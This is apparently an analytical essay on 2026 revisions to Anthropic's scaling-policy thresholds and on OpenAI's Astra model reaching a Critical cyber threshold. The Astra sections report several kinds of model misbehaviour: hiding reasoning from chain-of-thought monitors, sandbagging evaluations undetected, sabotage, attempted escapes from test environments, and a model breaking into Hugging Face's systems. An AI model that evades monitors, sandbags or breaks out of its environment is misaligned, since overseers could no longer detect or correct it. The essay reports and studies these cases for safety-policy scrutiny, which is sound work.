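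A simpler possibility is that Anthropic wanted its next generation of models to begin under the new rules, as OpenAI seems to have wanted for o3. The shared date could also be a coincidence. One awkward consequence of it was that Anthropic's first Risk Report, published with version 3.0, covered no model more capable than Opus 4.6. A report must include an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. If the company makes that determination between reports, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of the model.

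The system card contained such a discussion but came out 42 days after internal use began. Anthropic met the deadline only if it made its determination on or after 8 March, or decided that the model did not add significant risk. The latter is possible, because Anthropic rated the model's misalignment risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models. As with Claude Opus 4, compliance depends on the date of an internal decision that outsiders have not seen.

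Other events that week could also have influenced the timing. Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense over its usage policy, which bars using Claude for mass surveillance and for weapons that do not require human oversight. According to a news report reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), a Pentagon meeting between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fell on the same Tuesday as the rewrite. The dispute concerned how customers may use Claude, which the Responsible Scaling Policy does not govern, and nobody has shown that it affected the policy's text or date. Legal deadlines do not explain the timing any better, since Anthropic addresses the Californian and European rules largely in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

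### Whether Anthropic dropped the rule because it would soon bind

Critics were more concerned with the promise than with the exact day. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, listed the commitments that Anthropic had abandoned, including its commitment not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). In a follow-up post, he added that many people had relied on those promises when making important decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. By that standard, any pause had always depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea.

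In response, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, asked people to remember who had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance.

An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, replied that the company had always said it would need to revise the policy quickly. Karnofsky, by contrast, said the change had taken a year of hard work, so "we can revise anytime" poorly described how the company treated its policy. This shows that Anthropic did not drop the promise on a whim. But the resistance to the change came from inside the company, and people outside could not count on it.

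Anthropic and its critics agree more than their tone suggests about whether the rule was about to bind. Karnofsky wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 within two years, and no plausible way to have the required security by then without something like a pause. Asked why Anthropic had not waited until the last possible moment to change the rule, he answered that this moment "could be relatively soon" and that a change made then would look much worse. By the company's own account, then, the rewrite accommodated a coming generation of models. Anthropic announced the change openly, unlike Meta, which left its new rules for High models out of its launch-day posts.

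The main disagreement is about whether the promise to pause was worth keeping. Such a promise matters most when pausing would hurt the company, so a company that withdraws it as that point approaches has received credit for a promise it never had to act on. Karnofsky argued, however, that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and hire. He also did not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and thought that companies would do little harm by admitting this. GovAI similarly preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company will not follow, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Meta ended its automatic pause at the Critical level 43 days later, though there is no evidence that it was following Anthropic.

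Anthropic could instead have kept its old promise and used an escape clause only when it had to. METR's original proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky helped to develop in 2023, included such a clause. A company that invoked it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that continuing was no longer safe. Karnofsky did not think keeping the promise would obviously have been wrong, but he expected the announcement to cause little alarm and thought that, until then, two incompatible sets of goals would confuse staff.

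The second objection is stronger than the first, which is a guess about public opinion. A company that declared its own models unsafe would at least have given legislators something definite to respond to. Version 3.0 keeps part of that idea. If Anthropic concludes that industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because of its competitors, it must explain this in a Risk Report and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

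### Amodei's reply to Calvin

The argument resumed in October, after a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. On 19 October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, criticised the company's response to the backlash. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced Calvin's list of nine actions that seemed at odds with Anthropic's stated concern for safety. The fifth was version 3.0 of the policy, which Calvin criticised for abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. The sixth was the Frontier Compliance Framework, which he described as weaker and lacking binding provisions on internal use.

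Amodei replied on 21 October and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other items on the list better, including the draft bill. Most of the reply was about the company's wider strategy, a "race to the top" in which Anthropic builds AI responsibly and so pressures others to do the same. Amodei argued that this works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier. Version 3.0 rests on the same belief, since a company that must stay at the frontier to do any good cannot promise to stop while others continue.

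Amodei also listed nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. The most relevant was to hold back Mythos-class models, which Anthropic first had in February but did not make generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei estimated this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

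The example supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic will accept a commercial loss for safety, but it is less helpful as a defence of version 3.0. Anthropic had stated in the system card that the Responsible Scaling Policy was not the reason it withheld Mythos Preview from general release. The delay also affected only outside customers, while the old promise had covered training as well. Anthropic's own staff had been using Mythos Preview since the day that promise ended.

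## Anthropic's changes to capability thresholds, April to December 2026

Anthropic revised its rewritten policy four times between April and July 2026, changing two capability thresholds. It redefined the AI R&D threshold in April and again in July, and in May it rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The May revision is the hardest to defend, because Anthropic later reported that its models might give the kind of help the old wording described. The July revision made the AI R&D threshold harder to reach, but Anthropic announced in November that it had reached the revised threshold.

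| Revision in 2026 | Effect on a threshold | What came next | Did a model's classification depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | AI R&D: ruled out an easier reading, added a second route | Limited release of Mythos Preview, 5 days later | Probably not |
| 3.2, 29 April | None | Launch of Claude Fable 5, 41 days later | No |
| 3.3, 26 May | Novel weapons: mostly harder to reach | Launch of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 14 days later | Possibly |
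| 3.4, 8 July | AI R&D: harder to reach | Cut-off date for the August Risk Report, 7 days later | Not in August |

### What Anthropic meant by doubling

In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defined the AI R&D threshold as the ability to fit two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the speed at which AI systems improve or the productivity of the people who build them. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, 37 days after version 3.0, that it meant the speed of improvement.

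Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company considers the threshold met if it determines either of these:

- Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has accelerated dramatically. Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and automated research must be a plausible cause of much of the difference.

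"Doubling" could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and the first requires much faster growth. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing power grows ninefold. Progress doubles only if two years of this growth, a factor of 81, happens in one year. If AI instead doubles researchers' productivity, and they fit two years of work on algorithms into one while the supply of chips grows as before, effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 9, or 27. That is only a year and a half of ordinary progress.

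Version 3.1 therefore made the threshold harder to reach than under the productivity reading. But the April wording matched the March 2025 definition of AI R&D-5, which is good evidence that Anthropic did not invent it for Mythos Preview.

The revision also added a separate test for replacing the whole research staff, which Version 3.0 lacked, creating another way to cross the threshold. It replaced a fixed baseline, progress from 2018 to 2024, with an estimate of how fast AI would now improve without AI's help. Nobody can observe that rate, so the test depends more on the company's judgment. Anthropic called the revision minor on its update page. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it described the April changes as mostly clarifications but acknowledged that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

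Mythos Preview probably fell short of the threshold under either reading. In August, when Anthropic had stronger models, it still judged that AI had not doubled the speed of its research. Individual employees may have gained more than the company's research did as a whole, so Mythos Preview might have met a loose version of the productivity reading in April, but the March 2025 definition does not support that version.

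### More power for the trust

On 29 April, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of any Risk Report, even when the policy does not make one mandatory. Anthropic may keep these non-mandatory reviews private. It also let the trust approve the reviewers and required itself to brief the trust regularly.

This revision came 22 days after Mythos Preview's release and 41 days before Fable 5's launch. It changed no threshold or safeguard, so neither launch could have depended on it. A study that looked only at lead times would still rank it closer to a launch than version 2.1, which took effect 52 days before Claude Opus 4.

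The new power matters only if the trust uses it. The trust had not asked for a review of the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought it should at least request one next time.

### From helping a weapons team to replacing its expert

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is the successor to CBRN-4. Version 3.3 changed almost every part of it.

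| | Versions 3.0 to 3.2 | Since version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "significantly help threat actors" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
| Who uses it | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the team would otherwise need | Not specified | One of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, if it had only the best AI of 2023 |
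| Scale of the harm | "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19" | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Under the old wording, a model could meet the threshold by helping such a team a great deal, for instance by saving it months of work, without replacing a leading specialist. The new wording requires that the model's help let the team get from design to use of the weapon without an expert it would otherwise have had to recruit.

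*Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, called this "a strictly harder threshold to pass" and another weakening of the policy. The reviewer objected that Anthropic now treats the shortage of top experts as the only obstacle that matters.

The new threshold is not strictly narrower than the old one, because Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm. A model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. Anthropic also set the AI of 2023 as the baseline for comparison, so a model can still cross the threshold even if other recent models offer the same help. These two changes make the threshold stricter, but they probably matter less than the narrower main clause, because far fewer models could do a world-leading specialist's job than could significantly help a team that already has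 experts.

Anthropic said it changed the wording "to better track the threat model of concern". The new wording has the advantage of describing the weapons team, its budget and the expert it lacks. Under the old wording, two careful assessors could disagree about whether almost any strong model would "significantly help" a weapons team. Mowshowitz accepted that a model making up for the missing expert was a reasonable main scenario, but worried that Anthropic was looking only at that one.

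The August Risk Report makes the revision look worse. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in the report that its models may provide significant uplift, or added ability, to relevant threat actors, but do not meet the new threshold. The first part of that finding is close to the old threshold's wording. The models might still have fallen short of the old threshold, because it concerned weapons far worse than COVID-19 and because "may" is weaker than a finding that they do. Anthropic had also concluded in April that Mythos Preview was below it. Still, of the four revisions, this one is the most likely to have changed how Anthropic classified a model.

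Fable 5 could almost certainly have launched under the old wording, because since February Anthropic had no longer been required to hold back a model that crossed this threshold. Crossing it would have required the company to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most worrying threats.

Crossing a threshold would also have been awkward for Anthropic to explain in public. In each Risk Report, it must discuss whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard it recommends to the industry. For novel weapons, that standard probably means security near SL4. Anthropic would have had to discuss any shortfall, and the May revision made that discussion less likely.

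In the policy, Anthropic wrote that it "revises" the threshold, but in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it called the same change a clarification. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another analysis on LessWrong, rejected that description and questioned Anthropic's decision not to run new evaluations for the model. The decision relied on treating Opus 4.8 as no more capable than Mythos in the relevant areas, although Opus 4.8 had done better on two of the reported tests, one about evading the checks companies make on orders for genetic material and the other about RNA.

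Anthropic raised the threshold and also changed what it measured. A test of whether a model helps a team may reveal little about whether the model can replace the team's expert. If Anthropic had only raised the threshold, it would have had little need for new tests, since a model no stronger than one below the old threshold would also be below the new one.

The existing safeguards also had a serious gap that comparing policy texts would not have revealed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, where outside contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so people could review the traffic only by going back to the raw transcripts.

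Anthropic later searched those transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. It still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. Even the most strictly worded threshold could not have protected against users whom the safeguards did not cover.

### Why slower progress no longer counts

On 8 July, Anthropic revised its doubling test for AI research. Since April, the company had compared the pace of AI progress with the pace it would expect without AI's help. Under version 3.4, the pace must also be double "the fastest rate of extended progress" that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models. The new version also requires that the trend "seems likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the April text required that it "could".

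Suppose effective computing power used to grow ninefold a year and a chip shortage would now cut this to threefold, but with AI doing much of the research, growth stays at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without AI, because threefold growth takes two years to reach a factor of nine. This satisfies the April comparison but not the July one, which requires 81-fold growth a year because the fastest earlier rate was ninefold.

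Any situation that meets the July test also meets the April test, but some situations meet only the April test, so the revision loosened the framework. Anthropic did not change the separate criterion, which is met if a model could replace its entire research staff.

In the changelog, Anthropic said it wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and the better AI speeds up development further. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, there could be a strong argument that progress will continue at its present pace. Anthropic also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

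This is a sensible way to detect an acceleration, but it doesn't measure well how dangerous a model is. In the example, the model accounts for half of the progress. A thief with plenty of chips could use it to move much faster than Anthropic does, and Anthropic could speed up suddenly if the shortage ended. The threshold is partly meant to determine when a developer needs very strong security, and a developer's chip shortage does not make its model less attractive to steal.

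Anthropic loosened some reporting duties in the same revision. It must now share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. Most staff still receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic may also now set a report's cut-off date up to 30 days before publication. But it must now disclose when it has redacted something from the public version.

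### The August verdict

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the new test took effect. It came out on 14 August, so Anthropic used the full 30 days. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be low and the threshold not met, though with less confidence. Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into the company's products, which made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

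Anthropic would probably have reached the same verdict under the April text. Progress depends on chip supply as well as research, so AI would have to more than double the speed of research to double the speed of progress. If AI had not even doubled the speed of research, the stricter comparison added in July did not affect the verdict.

The report's evidence was less reassuring than its conclusion. The report disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. Mowshowitz noted that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equated with roughly a month of progress. Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated, meaning that models scored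 too high for the tests to measure further improvement.

METR, an outside reviewer, had already examined the same part of the February Risk Report, with access to five passages that Anthropic had redacted and to its answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case, though this does not mean the February verdict was wrong.

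Mowshowitz thought the new AI R&D wording was harder to understand but acceptable, and objected more to how freely companies change their rules. Mowshowitz expects a company to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model crosses it on a technicality and seems harmless, and to act as though a plainly dangerous model had crossed even if it is technically below. Mowshowitz thinks companies should sometimes be able to relax a rule, since otherwise they would never dare to write a strict one, but that they should need much better reasons than they do now, "especially in response to a pending event".

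The weapons revision fits the first of these expectations quite well. Anthropic changed the wording shortly before a launch and then reported that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic loosened the AI R&D test in July and declared it met four months later.

### The crossing in November

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October by filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the company's business and risks for investors, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It soon amended the filing. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that by 2 November Anthropic was warning that future models might soon reach the AI R&D threshold, while saying that its current models had not. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.

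Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and stated in the system card, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. On 10 November, the company announced in a second amendment to the prospectus that the threshold had been met, based on the models it expected to build.

The two statements are compatible under the policy, though they appear to conflict. Since April, Anthropic has needed to "observe or expect" a doubling of progress to cross the threshold. It could therefore conclude that Mythos 5.2 was not enough to double the pace of AI development but that later models would be. A rule that depends on expectations gives a company time to prepare, but it also makes the date of the crossing harder to check, because a forecast changes gradually and somebody has to decide when it has changed enough.

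Anthropic's promise to delay development when it has a clear lead covers highly capable models, meaning those that cross this threshold, including any that it "will imminently develop". The promise could therefore apply as soon as Anthropic expects a model to cross the threshold, but mandatory outside review may not begin until Anthropic has built such a model, because that review depends on which models a Risk Report covers.

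Crossing the threshold also means that the company's plans for this level apply, including research, monitoring, and Risk Reports that at least one independent expert party reviews. Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should be able to argue that even its most privileged employees, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing these risks, but says it cannot guarantee by itself that AI this advanced will be safe.

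If Anthropic had announced the crossing two days earlier, it could probably still have launched Mythos 5.2. The policy does not automatically stop a launch at this threshold, and the company had found that Mythos 5.2 itself had not reached it. The one-day gap is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic delayed the announcement to protect the launch.

The share sale may explain the date better. A company selling shares in the United States can be liable for leaving important facts out of its prospectus, so it has a strong reason to disclose such a conclusion before the sale. The sale may have determined when Anthropic announced the crossing, and perhaps when its leaders had to decide, without affecting how capable the models were. Lawyers might also prefer declaring a risk too early to declaring it too late.

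The July revision could still have delayed the crossing. Anthropic's August finding suggests that its models met neither version of the test in mid-July. At some point in the 118 days between the August report's cut-off date and 10 November, the company may have expected enough acceleration to meet the April test but not the July one. If so, the April version would have required an earlier announcement. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened without Anthropic's internal estimates from those months.

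### Criticism before the share sale

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had criticised the prospectus two days after the first filing for mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the alignment of Anthropic's models as a mostly ordinary problem. Mowshowitz described the core of the company's business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and noted that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals if it failed.

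Anthropic's conflict of interest is a more serious problem than the wording of the threshold. The company treats the onset of recursive self-improvement as a danger that calls for its strongest precautions, but told investors that its business depends on bringing it about. These positions are consistent if the company believes it can manage the danger, but its leaders then have a commercial interest in the event that their safety policy is supposed to restrain. That gives them a reason to write the threshold so that crossing it places few demands on the company.

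The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had announced that it had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary published on 19 November. The Future of Life Institute and its head, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. The institute called the race "reckless" in the title of its statement.

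The institute objected to the race itself, so no rewording of the threshold would have answered its complaint. Anthropic had made the decisive change in February, when it dropped its promise to pause. By November, the company could announce that it had crossed the threshold and continue, as long as it carried out its plans and reported on them.

### The pause on releases

On 30 November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay, 20 days after the second amendment.

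In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was convinced that developers needed to slow down, but still considered it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The essay proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and said the company had already begun working with embedded evaluators.

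The pause shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue when its policy does not clearly require it to. In October, Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if no other company did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, the company was holding back releases without waiting for its competitors.

However, a pause on general release addresses only part of the danger behind the AI R&D threshold. It makes misuse by customers less likely, but recursive self-improvement would happen inside the company, where employees and AI agents use models before release. A company could stop selling new models and devote more computing power to research with them. Limits on training and internal use would therefore address this danger more directly than a pause on releases.

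A pause that Anthropic announces in an essay is also easier to end than one that its policy requires. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, 22 days after announcing the crossing, version 3.4 was still the current text. It had not loosened the threshold again after crossing it, but it had not added the pause on releases to the policy either.

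## OpenAI's Astra, a Critical threshold reached before the rules were rewritten

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It had said on 18 August that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, but it launched Astra under version 2, which it had left unchanged since April 2025. Version 2 does not specify which safeguards a Critical model needs, so OpenAI had to decide on them while preparing the launch.

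### Twenty-seven days

After several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls and let the rest continue.

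| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Days from 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities | 0 |
| 18 August | Announced that it would rewrite the framework | 11 |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had put on hold | 21 |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release | 25 |
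| 3 September | Launched GPT-6 Astra | 27 |
| 28 September | Published guidelines for safety cases in training | 52 |
| 18 November | Described its safeguards for research, internal use and release | 103 |

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. The largest planned run, for future versions of Astra, was still on hold, and many other Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. Smaller-scale training continued under the new controls. The large run resumed on 28 August, four days before OpenAI announced whether Astra had crossed the threshold.

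A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system.

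OpenAI applied the Critical label to Astra and briefed reporters on it the same day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. It could have argued instead that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems. That it didn't is evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI interpreted its threshold in its own favor to protect the launch.

### The missing Critical standard

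Under version 2, OpenAI's duties grow as a model approaches and then reaches the Critical level.

| Stage | What version 2 requires |
|---|---|
| OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical | Additional safeguards and security controls during development, even if it has no plans to release the model |
| The model reaches Critical | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
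| Development continues | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm during development |
| Release | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm from the release |

The halt depends on a standard that version 2 does not contain. OpenAI included an appendix for High models with examples of safeguards, ways to test them, and six groups of required security practices, but included nothing similar for Critical models. That was reasonable in April 2025, when OpenAI had no Critical model and expected, but did not promise, to update the framework before it had one. Without that update, nobody outside the company could know what would end a halt.

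OpenAI had some warning that it would need the missing standard. It had released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, six months before the August finding. It had also committed to review the framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026, though it did not have to result in a revision.

Whether OpenAI complied with the halt rule depends first on when Astra "reached" Critical. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper tests. A finding that OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities fits best with a request for deeper tests. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy treated this kind of doubt as crossing the threshold, but OpenAI's framework has no such rule. The halt, the strictest rule in the framework, may therefore have taken effect only on 1 September and been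 satisfied the same day, when OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient.

In August, OpenAI acted as though the Critical rules already mattered. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, and that its framework required this. But the framework requires a halt in development, and a slowdown is enough only if OpenAI has already specified the Critical standard or the model has not yet reached the threshold.

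If the halt applied from 7 August, OpenAI's best defence is that its new security controls were the Critical standard. Version 2 does not require OpenAI to publish that standard or include it in the framework. The controls included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights, and OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet them. But OpenAI was still putting these controls in place on 7 August. On 18 August, it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements in the weeks after a security breach that summer.

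On 1 September, OpenAI first explained publicly what safeguards a Critical cyber model needs. They had to prevent malicious users from carrying out serious attacks with Astra, and detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model itself. These goals are sensible, but they set no standard for how well a safeguard must work before development or release can go ahead.

OpenAI most likely worked out its Critical requirements over the summer while some development of Astra continued. That would satisfy a lenient reading of the halt rule, but on a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had finished the requirements.

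### How OpenAI argued that the safeguards were sufficient

In its Safeguards Report for a release, OpenAI is supposed to judge each safeguard against an "efficacy threshold", the level of performance the safeguard has to reach. OpenAI's posts of 1 and 3 September gave test results and comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, but no efficacy thresholds.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused prohibited cyber requests designed to get past its training | 59% | 91.5% |
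| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task | 56% of tests | Never |
| Flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

The refusal figure means about one in twelve of these requests got past Astra's own training. OpenAI has further protections, including filters that check conversations and stricter refusals for accounts it considers risky. It limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first and planned to give more defenders access later. These measures should stop many of the attempts Astra does not refuse, but OpenAI did not report in either post how often an attacker could get past all of them.

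On 1 September, OpenAI said it believed the safeguards were sufficient for release, although a new round of attacks to test them was still under way. By launch day, it reported that it had performed new rounds. Announcing the conclusion before the last results were in was also a little awkward, but it does not show that the conclusion was wrong, since the company had already tested earlier versions of the safeguards extensively.

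The most expensive new safeguard was monitoring. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

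OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. From 7 August, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools inside the company, and at launch it extended a similar system to customers' use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI disclosed a weakness in monitoring on launch day. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

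Under Version 2, if a High or Critical model is able or inclined to undermine its safeguards, the argument that they are sufficient must still hold. OpenAI replied that its findings came largely from tests in which it had told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The case for release therefore depended heavily on how Astra tends to behave, because the monitors might not catch bad behavior.

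Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has only taught a model to do well on alignment tests. OpenAI had concentrated on training Astra to stay within its authorised scope and then tested whether it did, so its good behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence than it looks. The perfect score on the test about surrounding systems is encouraging, especially compared with 56% for the previous model, but it may not predict how Astra behaves in situations that resemble neither the training nor the test.

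Astra's ability to hide what it can do matters more for AI self-improvement, where a model could stay below a threshold by doing badly on purpose, than for cyber, where OpenAI had already rated Astra at the highest level.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the security breach, complained more broadly that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for outsiders to verify or disprove. Cotra wanted companies and investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence. OpenAI's argument about Astra has the same problem, because readers cannot check whether 91.5% is high enough, only that it is higher than 59%.

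### Who made the decision

OpenAI did not say who made either capability decision in its posts of 7 August and 1 September. The question attracted attention because the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

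Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, so they differ less than they appear to. The Next Web raised the concern that no single team still had a full view of the risks, but added that specialists may work better close to the engineers. The reorganisation did not change who has formal authority under version 2. It could have changed who prepared the evidence about Astra, although nobody has shown that it affected the result.

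### A second cause for the rewrite

Astra was one of two reasons OpenAI gave on 18 August for changing its approach. The other was an incident it had disclosed earlier in the summer, in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of cyber abilities. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards for the test. It was also not monitoring the model, because it had underestimated what the model could do, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

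The breach alone could have justified a rewrite, because version 2 requires protection against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment" of High cyber models, and it is unclear whether a test run counts. The breach also explains part of Astra's delay, since OpenAI described the two-week pause in training as a response to it. But OpenAI decided to monitor all of Astra's tool use as a direct result of the Critical finding.

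OpenAI insisted that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. This is believable because the company had expected since April 2025 to update the framework before any model became Critical. But the breach and the Critical threshold both came within the same few weeks, so the date of the announcement is weak evidence of which one prompted it.

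### New practices without a new framework

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by 5 December 2026, 109 days after announcing the rewrite. In the post designating Astra as Critical, OpenAI linked to the April 2025 update as the framework it was applying. OpenAI has since introduced major changes through blog posts.

On 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but the company called that an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

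The guidelines set out a procedure, which 卜 described in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering the model's alignment training, the systems that contain it, and the monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond.
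3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
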